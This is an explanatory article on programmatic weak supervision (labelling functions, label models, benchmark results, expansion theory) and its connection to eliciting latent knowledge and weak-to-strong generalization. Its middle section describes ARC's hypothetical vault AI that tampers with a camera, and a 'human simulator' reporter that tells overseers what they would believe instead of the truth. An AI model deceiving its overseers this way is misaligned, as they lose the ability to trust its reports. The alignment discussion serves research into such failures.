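# What programmatic weak supervision teaches about eliciting latent knowledge from pretrained models

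## What do weak supervision and the elicitation of latent knowledge have in common?

Programmatic weak supervision trains machine-learning models without large sets of hand-labelled examples. Practitioners write rules that are quick to produce but error-prone, apply them to their data, and train a model on the resulting labels. Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A large model may encode facts that its overseers do not know, and they want truthful reports of those facts even though they cannot check every answer. In both cases, people hope to get a model that is better than the supervision they can give it.

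In ordinary supervised training, a model receives inputs paired with correct outputs, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match these labels. A clean label is one that people trust to be correct, and it usually costs money. Language models get most of their training in a first phase, pretraining, which needs no human labels. They predict missing or upcoming words in huge amounts of text, and the text itself contains the right answers. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

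### The three-stage pipeline

A labelling function is a rule, program, prompt or model that either assigns a label to an example or abstains. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a pair of them to label the sentiment of reviews. If a text contains "incredible", the label is positive; if it contains "horrible", the label is negative; otherwise there is no label. Such rules take a minute to write and can easily be run on a million reviews. But they make mistakes, such as labelling "an incredible waste of money" positive, and they have low coverage, meaning that they label only a small share of the examples. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists other sources that can serve as labelling functions, including databases of known facts, models built for related tasks, off-the-shelf software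 and individual crowd workers.

The next stage merges the votes. Running every function over every example gives a large table with many blanks and some contradictions, and a label model turns each row into a single weak label, usually a probability. For example, the review "An incredible cast in a horrible film" gets one positive vote and one negative vote, so a majority vote ends in a tie. Suppose the label model estimates that the "horrible" rule is 90% accurate and the "incredible" rule is 70% accurate. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and that the rules err independently given the true label. If the review is negative, the chance of seeing these two votes is proportional to 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. If it is positive, the chance is proportional to 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. The weak label is then "negative" with probability 0.27 / 0.34, about 0.79. Label models can estimate such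 accuracies without any true labels, from how the functions agree and disagree.

Finally, practitioners train a student on the weak labels. The student is given the whole review, not just two keywords, so it can pick up other words and phrasings that go along with praise or complaint, though it isn't guaranteed to. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only weighs individual words can fit these labels perfectly by putting large weights on "incredible" and "horrible" and none on anything else. It then repeats every mistake the rules make and can only guess on reviews the rules don't label. When Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that turns sentences into vectors, the student was more accurate than the rules where the rules had voted, and did reasonably well where they had abstained.

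Developers using this pipeline normally still keep a small set of clean labels for checking rules and adjusting settings, and another for the final test.

### From distant supervision to Snorkel

The method grew out of attempts to extract facts from text. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) wanted to train a classifier to identify the relation a text expresses between two names, such as a person and a birthplace. A standard hand-labelled corpus held only about 17,000 examples, so they took 1.8 million facts covering 102 relations from Freebase, a public database. Whenever a Wikipedia sentence mentioned two things that Freebase linked, they treated the sentence as an example of that link. This works well for "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" but badly for "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", which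 gives no clue that Nantes is in France. Across enough sentences, the useful patterns outweighed the misleading ones, and the classifier extracted 10,000 facts, of which 67.6% were correct.

Distant supervision, as this approach became known, relied on one heuristic and took its labels to be free of error, as Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models in the Loop*. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, dropped both restrictions. Their users write several labelling functions, which may overlap and contradict one another, and a probabilistic model of the votes works out how far to trust each. Earlier teams had put their rules in a fixed order and kept the first label that any rule returned. Ratner and colleagues took the same rules from three such projects, in news, genomics and pharmacogenomics, and merged the votes with their model instead. The F1 score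 rose by 2.34 points on average. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that a system finds.)

That is a modest gain, but the theoretical result in the same paper is stronger. Under certain assumptions, with a fixed set of rules, the error falls as the number of *unlabelled* examples grows, at the same rate as it would with hand-labelled ones. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as much unlabelled text but no further work from the experts.

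Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel*, the first complete system based on the idea, and tested it on six tasks. On the four that involved extracting relations from text, Snorkel improved on earlier heuristic methods, mostly distant supervision, by 132% on average. The gains varied widely. F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4 (about 13%) on health records, and from 15.4 to 54.2 (about 250%) on finding married couples in news articles. The comparison with hand labelling is more informative because the baseline is stronger. On the four tasks with hand-labelled training sets, Snorkel came within 3.60% of the hand-labelled results on average, and it matched them on the married couples task.

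In a user study reported in the same paper, researchers with little or no experience of Snorkel spent a day learning to write labelling functions, with two and a half hours set aside for writing their own. Their models averaged an F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd workers' labels. The paper reports a 2.8-fold gain in speed.

In one of the six tasks, the student could not apply the rules that produced its training labels. Radiologists helped write those rules, which labelled each X-ray from the text of its report, but the student was given only the images. It therefore had to find visual signs of its own. It scored 72.0 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100, while the same network trained on hand labels scored 76.2. The network had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

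The vocabulary has changed little since. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), a paper on generating the rules automatically, still describes labelling functions that vote or abstain and a label model that merges their votes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Pretrained language models are now also used as sources of votes. Smith and colleagues asked such models several narrow questions about each example, such as whether a comment asks the reader to do something, and combined the answers. In many cases this worked better than asking directly whether the comment was spam. They concluded that large pretrained models "know more than they realize", in that a model may answer all the useful questions and still not put the answers together.

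This is a mild case of latent knowledge, which is information that a model encodes but does not report or use by default. Elicitation means getting the model to report or use that information, rather than teaching it something new. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a more worrying scenario associated with the term.

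"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. But the predictor could hardly predict the footage from a tampered camera without representing, somewhere in its computation, that the plan tampers with the camera. The people overseeing the system need to know this and can't learn it from the video.

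The natural remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People can train the reporter on simple plans, where they are confident of the answers, and hope that it stays truthful on complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

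- The **direct translator** reports what the model knows. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and converts its position into the human category.
- The **human simulator** reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If the camera shows a diamond, its answer is "yes", whatever the predictor has worked out about the camera.

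The two give the same answers on the simple plans, so we can't tell them apart by training score alone. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The vault is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so a conceivable failure counts against a method even if nobody knows how likely it is. However, some experiments support the idea of a gap between what a model encodes and what it reports. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a language model's internal activity helps predict whether a statement is true even when its output is misleading.

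### Weak-to-strong generalization

Experiments on this problem are difficult because someone has to know the answer to check whether a model has revealed something its overseers could not know. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this by analogy, using a small language model in place of the fallible human and a large one in place of the more capable system. They fine-tuned the small model on clean labels, collected its predictions on new examples, including its mistakes, and then fine-tuned the large model on those predictions. They also fine-tuned the large model on clean labels to get a ceiling, which is roughly how well it can do the task with good supervision.

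Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the stronger student outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the clean-label ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 15 / 20 = 0.75. It equals the student's accuracy only by coincidence. With a supervisor at 50%, the same student would have a PGR of 25 / 30, or 0.83. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, small changes in the student's accuracy cause large changes in the PGR. If the supervisor is at 78% and the ceiling at 80%, one point of student accuracy moves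 the PGR by 0.5.

Burns and colleagues expected the student to do better than its labels because of what it had already learned. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor would then only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows." A high PGR does not prove this hypothesis about why training works, since the student might also have learned something new during training.

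Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this idea precise in a small mathematical model. Each task depends on one direction in a space with *d* dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace with *s* dimensions but has not identified the direction. They prove that training on a weak model's outputs finds the direction with a number of examples that grows like *s*^1.5 and does not depend on *d*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 1,000 examples when *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, while a learner without pretraining would need at least 10,000. In this setting, the weak labels identify a direction that pretraining had nearly located. The proof covers two-layer networks and idealized data, and it assumes that almost all the training inputs already lie in the right subspace. It therefore shows that elicitation in this sense is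 possible, but not how much of it happens in a real language model.

### How the parts correspond

Burns and colleagues call their set-up both a special type of weakly supervised learning and a general way to study problems like eliciting latent knowledge. Lang and colleagues use the same mathematics for keyword rules and a weaker language model, treating each as a function that labels some examples, correctly or not, and leaves the rest unlabeled.

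| Part | Programmatic weak supervision | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Labelling functions | Fallible overseers, or a small model in their place |
| Student | The model trained on weak labels | A pretrained model, or a reporter attached to one |
| Clean labels | A small validation set | Trusted answers to questions that people can check |
| Hoped-for result | Accuracy beyond that of the rules | A direct translator |
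| Result to avoid | A copy of the rules | A human simulator |

The two problems differ most in whether clean labels are available. A team that builds a sentiment classifier can always pay someone to read a few hundred more reviews. The guards of the diamond can get trusted answers about simple plans, but there may be nobody who can give them such answers about the plans that matter most. It is therefore an open question whether the techniques that help a student model become more accurate than the keyword rules it learned from would also get truthful answers from a model when the same video fools all its overseers.

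## How can sources be weighed without knowing any true labels?

A label model has to estimate how reliable each source is from the votes alone. It can do this because accurate sources tend to agree with one another, while a source that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question agrees with any other source only half the time.

Suppose that three sources, A, B and C, each label the same 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and never abstain. Half of the reviews are positive. A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%. Each source is as accurate on positive reviews as on negative ones, and the sources err independently given the true label. The label model has none of this information. It has only the votes, which on average fall out like this:

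| Votes | Reviews |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 390 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 270 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 190 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 150 |

### Alternating between labels and errors

Many label models build on a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for estimating the error rates of human observers. It gives each source an error table, which lists the probability of each possible vote given each possible true label. The table can show, for example, that a source often calls neutral reviews positive but rarely makes the same mistake with negative ones.

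If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the error tables by counting, and if we had the tables, we could work out the probable labels, as in the earlier example of the "incredible" and "horrible" rules. We have neither, so the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM).

1. Start with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote.
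2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each source departs from them. This gives an error table for each source and an estimate of how common each class is.
3. Use the tables to recompute the label probabilities. For each example, the probability of a class is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by the chance of each source's vote if that class were the true one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. An example that is 70% likely to be positive now counts as 0.7 of a positive example and 0.3 of a negative one.

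In the 1,000 reviews, A agrees with the majority 850 times, B 810 times and C 730 times, so the first estimates of their accuracies are 85%, 81% and 73%. The estimates for B and C are too high because each source's own vote counts towards the majority it is scored against. But the estimates already rank the sources correctly, and step 3 uses this to give the majority a 98% chance of being right when all three sources agree and only a 67% chance when A disagrees with the other two. Counting again with these probabilities lowers the estimates for B and C to 77% and 66%. Further rounds slowly bring all three estimates towards the true 90%, 70% and 60%.

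Each round of EM makes the observed votes at least as probable as before under the estimated tables. But EM can converge to a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

### A model of how the votes arise

Ratner and colleagues' data programming starts from a description of how each row of votes comes about. In the basic version, the true label is positive or negative with equal chance. Each labelling function *j* then votes with probability β*ⱼ*, its coverage, and abstains otherwise. When it votes, it is right with probability α*ⱼ*. The probability of a true label together with a row of votes is therefore ½ multiplied by one factor for each function:

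- β*ⱼ*α*ⱼ* if the function votes correctly,
- β*ⱼ*(1 − α*ⱼ*) if it votes wrongly,
- 1 − β*ⱼ* if it abstains.

The true label is never observed, so the method sums this probability over both possible labels to get the probability of the votes alone. It then looks for the values of α and β that make the whole table of votes most probable.

This version uses one accuracy per function where Dawid and Skene use a whole table, and it handles abstentions explicitly. It also allows for functions whose errors aren't independent. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the model as a factor graph to which users can add terms for known relationships, such as two functions being similar or one correcting another. Because few users can specify such relationships well, later researchers have tried to learn them from the votes or from the functions' source code.

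The guarantee that the error falls as unlabelled data grow applies to this kind of model, because α and β are estimated from how often each combination of votes occurs, and more examples make those frequencies more precise. But more data only bring the estimates closer to the best fit the assumed model allows. If several functions share mistakes that the model treats as independent, that best fit is wrong.

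### Accuracy from three agreements

FlyingSquid, a label model that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the repeated rounds of fitting. Its triplet method takes sources three at a time and solves for their accuracies directly.

Write a positive label as +1 and a negative label as −1. Let *y* be the true label of a review and λ*ᵢ* the vote of source *i*. The product λ*ᵢy* is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average over all reviews, *aᵢ*, measures the reliability of the source:

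*aᵢ* = E[λ*ᵢy*] = 2 × accuracy − 1

A source that guesses has *a* = 0, and a perfect source has *a* = 1. We can't compute *aᵢ* from this definition, because it contains *y*. However, we can compute the average product of two sources' votes, which is the share of reviews on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. And since *y*² = 1, the true label drops out:

λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ* = (λ*ᵢy*)(λ*ⱼy*)

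Assume, as in the example, that the classes are balanced, that each source is equally accurate on both classes, and that the errors are conditionally independent. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

E[λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*] = *aᵢaⱼ*

Three sources give three such equations with three unknowns. To find the reliability of A, multiply the two equations that contain A and divide by the one that doesn't:

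*a*_A² = E[λ_Aλ_B] × E[λ_Aλ_C] / E[λ_Bλ_C]

In the 1,000 reviews, A and B agree 660 times and disagree 340 times, so their average product is 0.32. A and C agree 580 times, which gives 0.16, and B and C agree 540 times, which gives 0.08. So *a*_A² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, and *a*_A = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, or accuracies of 70% and 60%.

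These numbers come out exactly because the example uses average counts. In a real sample of 1,000 reviews, each average product would have a typical error of about 0.03. If the figure for B and C came out as 0.05 instead of 0.08, the estimate of *a*_A would be slightly above 1, which is impossible. With 100,000 reviews the typical error is about 0.003, and an error that size in the same figure leaves *a*_A between 0.78 and 0.82. The method is least stable when the sources are weak, because it then divides by a small number. Extra sources help because one can average a source's estimates over all the triplets it belongs to, of which there are 36 when there are ten sources.

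MeTaL, another label model from Ratner's group, also uses how the functions vote together to recover their accuracies. Its technique is similar to matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table from the pattern in the rest. Both MeTaL and FlyingSquid require the frequency of each class as input.

### Why most sources must beat chance

A square root can be positive or negative. If A, B and C had reliabilities of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2, all three products would stay the same, but the sources would be right only 10%, 30% and 40% of the time, and every true label would be the opposite of what we thought. Both accounts predict the same votes, so we can't tell which is correct from any amount of unlabelled data.

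The votes do show which sources are on the same side of chance. If only C were worse than chance, it would disagree with A and B more often than it agreed with them, so its products with both would be negative. The only remaining unknown is which group is better than chance, and label models assume that most sources are. Starting EM from the majority vote has much the same effect but leaves the assumption unstated.

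Weighing sources without true labels requires some assumption about how the votes relate to those labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* that if any votes could go with any true labels, no method could do better than guessing. They assume that, for each class, most labelling functions are right more often than they are wrong, reasoning that people write the rules and only occasionally write a bad one. When they instead assumed that every function beats chance on every class, their label model's average score fell from 69.0 to 67.6, because real sets of rules don't satisfy this stricter assumption.

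A few clean labels can also settle the question. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative of the Dawid–Skene procedure to estimate how well a set of classifiers performs. The paper analyses a simplified case in which an algorithm first divides the unlabelled examples into two groups, then uses clean labels only to decide which group is positive. The error from the second step falls exponentially with the number of clean labels. In experiments with 1,000 unlabelled examples and between 20 and 100 labelled ones, the full method estimated performance with 5.1 times less error than using the labelled examples alone.

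### Majority vote and weighted vote

Once a label model has estimated the accuracies, it can use them to weight the votes. When errors are independent and the classes are balanced, the most accurate rule gives a source with accuracy *p* a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. A gets a weight of 2.20, B 0.85 and C 0.41. B and C together have a weight of about 1.25, so A outweighs them even when both disagree with it.

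A simple majority vote is right on 834 of the 1,000 reviews, or 83.4%. On the 150 reviews where A disagrees with every other source, A is right 108 times and the majority 42 times. The weighted vote sides with A on all 150, so it is right on 834 − 42 + 108 = 900 reviews, or 90%.

This is no better than using A by itself, since the weighted vote always follows A. But B and C still affect the probability attached to each weak label. The probability that A is right is 97% when all three agree, 93% when only C disagrees, 85% when only B disagrees and 72% when both disagree. A student trained on these probabilities can give less weight to the doubtful cases.

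Weights make less difference when the sources are similarly accurate. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker sources together outweigh the strongest, so the weighted vote always gives the same label as a majority vote, and both are right 82.6% of the time.

### What the weighting buys in practice

For years it was hard to tell how much label models helped, because researchers often tested them on private datasets, and two papers could use the same texts under the same dataset name but with entirely different labelling functions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) therefore assembled *WRENCH*, a benchmark of 22 public datasets, each with a fixed set of between 3 and 164 labelling functions. Fourteen of the datasets are classification tasks, such as detecting spam or identifying the topic of a news story. The other eight are sequence-tagging tasks, in which a model marks the words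 that name things such as people or diseases.

They combined the label models with several kinds of student and compared more than 120 variants. Only the reference students trained on clean labels. But they chose each method's settings using labelled validation sets of between 99 and 12,000 examples, so the results describe weak supervision with some access to clean labels.

The table below gives average classification scores, measured by accuracy on some datasets and F1 on others. The first column of scores is for the merged votes themselves, the next is for a small neural network trained on them, and the last is for BERT, a pretrained language model, on the ten text datasets only.

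| Label model | Merged votes alone | Small network as student | BERT as student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| Dawid–Skene | 53.4 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Data programming | 55.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| MeTaL | 58.4 | 68.0 | 69.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 45.0 | 58.7 | 50.3 |

When the merged votes were scored directly, only MeTaL beat the majority vote, by 1.5 points. But students trained on MeTaL's labels did worse than students trained on majority-vote labels, by 1.1 points for the small network and 2.2 points for BERT. Training the small network on probabilities instead of definite labels raised its score by about a point with either method, so the majority vote stayed ahead. One likely reason MeTaL lost its lead is that a student can even out some of the errors in its labels, so slightly better labels help less than they seem to.

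The averages don't show how much the best label model varied across datasets. FlyingSquid supplied the labels for the best pipeline on four of the 14 classification datasets, despite its poor average. MeTaL and data programming did so on three each, and Dawid–Skene, majority vote and weighted majority vote on one each. On the remaining dataset, the best method trained the label model and the student together. Some of these wins are probably luck, because the margins are small and the comparison covered 83 methods. On Yelp reviews, for example, the best pipeline used FlyingSquid's labels and scored 95.45, while a pipeline with Dawid–Skene labels scored 95.01.

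Zhang and colleagues also generated artificial labelling functions to see when the choice of label model matters. With ten functions that were right 75% of the time on average, the label models' performance differed more as the gap between the best and worst functions widened. It also differed more when the functions rarely voted than when they all voted often. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the weights matter only when the sources are unequal enough for the weights to overturn a majority.

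In sequence tagging, the best label model beat the majority vote by less than a point once BERT was trained on the labels, averaging 66.5 against 65.6. That model, a type of hidden Markov model, was the only one in the comparison that used the text as well as the votes.

Better labels could matter far more than these differences suggest. On the nine text datasets that had clean training labels, BERT averaged 91.0 when trained on them and 78.0 when trained on majority-vote labels. This gap depends heavily on the labelling functions. The best weakly supervised pipeline came within two points of clean labels on Yelp but trailed by 28 points on ChemProt, a task about relations between chemicals and proteins. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the quality of the labelling functions before applying weak supervision to a new task. For classification, they suggest trying MeTaL and the majority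 vote first as label models.

### A label model trained in advance

All the label models described so far, except majority vote, estimate their parameters again for each dataset. Wu and colleagues trained a *hyper label model* that labels new datasets without re-estimating its parameters.

An ideal method would take a table of votes, list every assignment of true labels under which most labelling functions beat chance on each class, and average those assignments. If nothing favours one assignment over another, this average has the smallest expected squared error. But 1,000 reviews with binary labels have 2^1000 possible assignments, far too many to check.

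A neural network can learn to approximate the average. Wu and colleagues generated random tables of votes together with random true labels, and kept the pairs for which the assumption held, about 23% of them. They trained the network to predict the labels from the votes. Every valid assignment is equally likely to appear in this training data, so the predictions that minimise the training loss are the ideal method's averages. The network links each vote to the other votes by the same function and to the other votes on the same example, so its predictions don't depend on the order of the functions or the examples. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used no real data.

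On the 14 classification datasets from *WRENCH*, the hyper label model averaged 69.0, compared with 67.6 for constrained label learning (the best earlier method), 65.5 for MeTaL and 65.0 for the majority vote. The hyper label model averaged 0.2 seconds per dataset, compared with 73 seconds for data programming and 12 for FlyingSquid.

The lead of 1.4 points over the best competitor is modest, and the larger lead of 4.0 points over the majority vote comes from only four datasets. On the other ten, the two methods were within 2.3 points, and the majority vote was often equal or slightly ahead. More than half of the average gain comes from the Census dataset alone, where 83 rules predict people's income and the score rose from 22.2 to 56.1.

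Wu and colleagues also trained students on each method's labels, this time tuning the students on weak labels instead of clean ones. The average scores were 69.4 for the hyper label model, 68.1 for constrained label learning, 66.7 for the majority vote and 65.2 for MeTaL, which still scored below the majority vote. Without Census, the hyper label model's lead over the majority vote falls from 2.7 points to 1.0.

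Dawid and Skene's method did badly in these experiments. It averaged 44.5 before any student model was trained, and its F1 on Census was zero because it correctly identified none of the positive cases. Wu and colleagues conjecture that crowdsourcing methods suit a different kind of table. Crowd workers each label a few examples and are usually right, whereas labelling functions run on every example and can be very noisy on data their writers never looked at.

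### How far to trust the probabilities

Many pipelines use a label model's probabilities to decide which labels to keep, for example by accepting every label above 0.9. If only 60% of those labels are correct, the student will learn from a badly flawed dataset, and the votes alone may not reveal the problem. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check the probabilities. The method gives a range for the share of examples in a group that have a particular label, without assuming that the sources err independently.

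The method starts from known facts about the sources, such as how often each one is wrong and how often they disagree. The ends of the interval are the lowest and highest shares among all assignments of labels, or of label probabilities, that fit these facts. Finding them is a linear optimization problem, which computers solve quickly.

In the film-review example, A disagrees with both B and C on 150 of the 1,000 reviews. If we know only that A makes 100 errors in total, at most 100 of them can fall in this group, so A is right on at least 50 of the 150 and its accuracy there is between 33% and 100%. If we also know that B makes 300 errors and C makes 400, only accuracies between 60% and 80% fit the observed votes. The independence assumption gave a single figure of 72%, which is correct here, but the interval would hold even if the sources shared mistakes.

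The method needs error rates, which Álvarez and colleagues estimated in their experiments from 100 randomly chosen clean labels. Estimates from so few labels are rough. If we allow each of the three error rates in the example to be off by one standard error, the interval widens from 60–80% to about 34–100%, which is hardly informative. The intervals become more useful with many sources and large groups of examples. On a dataset of animal images with 36 labelling functions, they were narrow enough to be practical and contained the true shares.

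The same set of possible assignments also yields label probabilities, chosen to minimise the worst-case loss. Álvarez and colleagues compared these probabilities with those from six other methods, including FlyingSquid and the hyper label model, on eight datasets. Theirs were the best or close to the best on most measures, though the comparison favours them somewhat because only one of the six competitors also used the 100 clean labels. The calibration error of their probabilities, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, averaged about 0.18, against 0.29 for the majority vote. It was still 0.20 or more on five of the eight datasets, so even with some clean labels, a weak label's stated probability can be far from its real chance of being right.

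## Why can a student be more accurate than its labels?

Training on weak labels pushes a student to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. We would therefore expect a student flexible enough to fit every label to be exactly as accurate as its supervisor. It would have no basis for a prediction on examples without a label.

But students often do better than this, in two ways that Lang and colleagues analyse separately. In pseudolabel correction, the student correctly labels examples that were given the wrong weak label. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples that had no weak label.

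On the examples that do have a label, and with only two classes, the accounting is simple:

student's error = weak labels' error + new mistakes − corrections

A student that copies its weak labels is only as accurate as they are. To be more accurate, it has to disagree with some of them, and its corrections (right answers where the weak label was wrong) have to outnumber its new mistakes (wrong answers where the weak label was right). It has to do this even though nothing in the training data marks which labels are wrong.

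Not every student is more accurate than its labels. With clean labels, Lang and colleagues' word-based and SentenceBERT students have similar accuracy, at 84.9% and 89.4%. With labels from the "incredible" and "horrible" rules, the SentenceBERT student still reaches 81.8%, but the word-based student falls to 50.1% because it classifies every unlabelled review as negative. The word-based student has enough capacity to represent a good classifier, but it can fit the weak labels using only those two words, so training doesn't teach it to use others.

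### Why earlier guarantees miss the effect

Earlier work on weak supervision had already proved limits on the student's error. FlyingSquid comes with such a bound, and Lang and colleagues worked out what it amounts to for a simplified version of the two-word rule. They assume that the classes are equally common, that the rule covers both equally often, and that its labels are wrong at the same rate α on both. Even if the label model has learned all these frequencies perfectly, the bound is no better than

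error ≤ P(covered) × 4α(1 − α) + P(uncovered)

The formula comes from adding up, for each review, the gaps between the label model's probabilities and the true probabilities of the two classes. The text determines the true class, so the true probabilities are 1 and 0. Where the rule is right, the label model gives the true class a probability of 1 − α and the other class α, so the gaps add up to 2α. Where the rule is wrong, they add up to 2(1 − α). The rule is wrong on a fraction α of covered reviews, so the average over them is (1 − α) × 2α + α × 2(1 − α), which is 4α(1 − α). On an uncovered review, the label model can only give each class a probability of 1/2, so the gaps add up to 1.

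If 11% of the labels are wrong, 4α(1 − α) is about 0.39, so the bound allows the student to be wrong on 39% of covered reviews, over three times the labels' own error rate. The bound on covered reviews exceeds α whenever α is below 75%, so it cannot show that a student has corrected a useful rule. The full bound also counts every uncovered review as an error, although a coin toss would get about half of them right. With 6% coverage, as in the film-review experiment, the bound on the error rate across all reviews is 0.96.

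The bound depends on the student only through a term for how badly the student fits its weak labels, which Lang and colleagues leave out because it could only make the bound larger. The bound therefore also has to hold for the word-based student, which learns nothing beyond the rule.

The guarantee for data programming has a different weakness. It assumes that once we know the weak label, the text contains no further information about the true label. Lang and colleagues point out that if this were so, training a student would gain us nothing.

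### Errors that follow a rule

Another body of theory treats wrong labels as random noise. Suppose we randomly flip 11% of a set of correct labels. Most reviews that call a film "an incredible burden" would still have the label "negative", and a student with enough data would learn to predict the majority label.

The two-word rule, by contrast, labels all of those reviews positive unless they also contain "horrible". More data can't average this error out, because it is the same every time. The error also follows a simple pattern, so the student can easily learn it.

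In synthetic experiments, Burns and colleagues found that how much a student improves on its supervisor depends heavily on how easily it can simulate the supervisor's errors. When the errors were very easy to simulate, the student hardly improved, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, a sign that it had learned the errors. They argue that a student that can't predict the errors at all can average them out and do much better than its supervisor. The human simulator in the vault example is an extreme case of learning the errors, since it has learned to reproduce whatever its overseers would get wrong.

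When labels come from rules, we need to explain why a capable student would fail to learn something as simple as the rule.

### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues' explanation starts with the **neighbourhood** of an example, which is a set of other examples that resemble it, such as all fluent paraphrases of a review. Their theorems work with any definition of neighbourhood, provided that if A is in B's neighbourhood, B is also in A's.

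A student is **robust** at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same label. Ordinary training rarely makes a student robust at every example, so Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their theorems for students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

**Expansion** measures how well two groups of examples are connected. Let group *B* be the negative reviews that the rule labels correctly and group *A* the negative reviews that it mislabels. The groups have expansion *c* if, for every sufficiently large subset *U* of *B*,

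(share of *A* with a neighbour in *U*) > *c* × (share of *B* that is in *U*)

With *c* = 0.85, for instance, the neighbours of any 80% of the correctly labelled reviews include more than 68% of the mislabelled ones. A threshold *q* sets how large a subset must be for the condition to apply. The condition only has to hold for subsets that a student of the given type could produce, such as the reviews on which the student is both robust and correct.

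Paraphrases can connect examples the rule labels wrongly to examples it labels correctly, because they change the words that trigger the rule without changing the meaning. For example, a reviewer who called a film "an incredible burden" could as easily have called it "a horrible burden". A rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative would be wrong only about the first version.

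### Correcting wrong labels

Suppose the rule has labelled 1,000 negative reviews, 890 correctly and 110 wrongly. Suppose also that *c* = 0.85 and that the student is robust on all 1,000.

This student can't copy its labels, because it is robust. If it did copy them, it would be right on all 890 correctly labelled reviews. At least 85% of the 110 mislabelled reviews have a neighbour among those 890, and a robust student has to give them the same answer, "negative". It would therefore be right on at least 94 of the mislabelled reviews, which contradicts the assumption that it copied their labels.

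The student can fit more of the wrong labels only by getting some correctly labelled neighbours wrong. If it gets a tenth of the correctly labelled examples wrong, it disagrees with 89 more labels but can fit at most nine or ten more of the wrong ones. Training that minimises disagreement with the weak labels therefore favours the correct labels.

The same reasoning limits how many mistakes a student can make. Suppose it disagrees with 120 of the 1,000 labels. In the worst case that expansion allows, about 90 of these disagreements are corrections and 30 are new mistakes. The student repeats the other 20 wrong labels, so it makes about 50 mistakes in total, less than half as many as the labels contain.

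The main theorem on pseudolabel correction puts this in a simpler but looser form. For the covered examples of one class,

err(student, truth) ≤ err(student, weak labels) + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] × P(student not robust)

Without expansion, we could only bound the student's error by its disagreement with the labels plus α, because each of its mistakes is either a disagreement or a copy of a wrong label. Expansion reduces the second part, and once *c* is above 2/3, the bound for a robust student is lower than the disagreement. The last term accounts for examples on which the student isn't robust.

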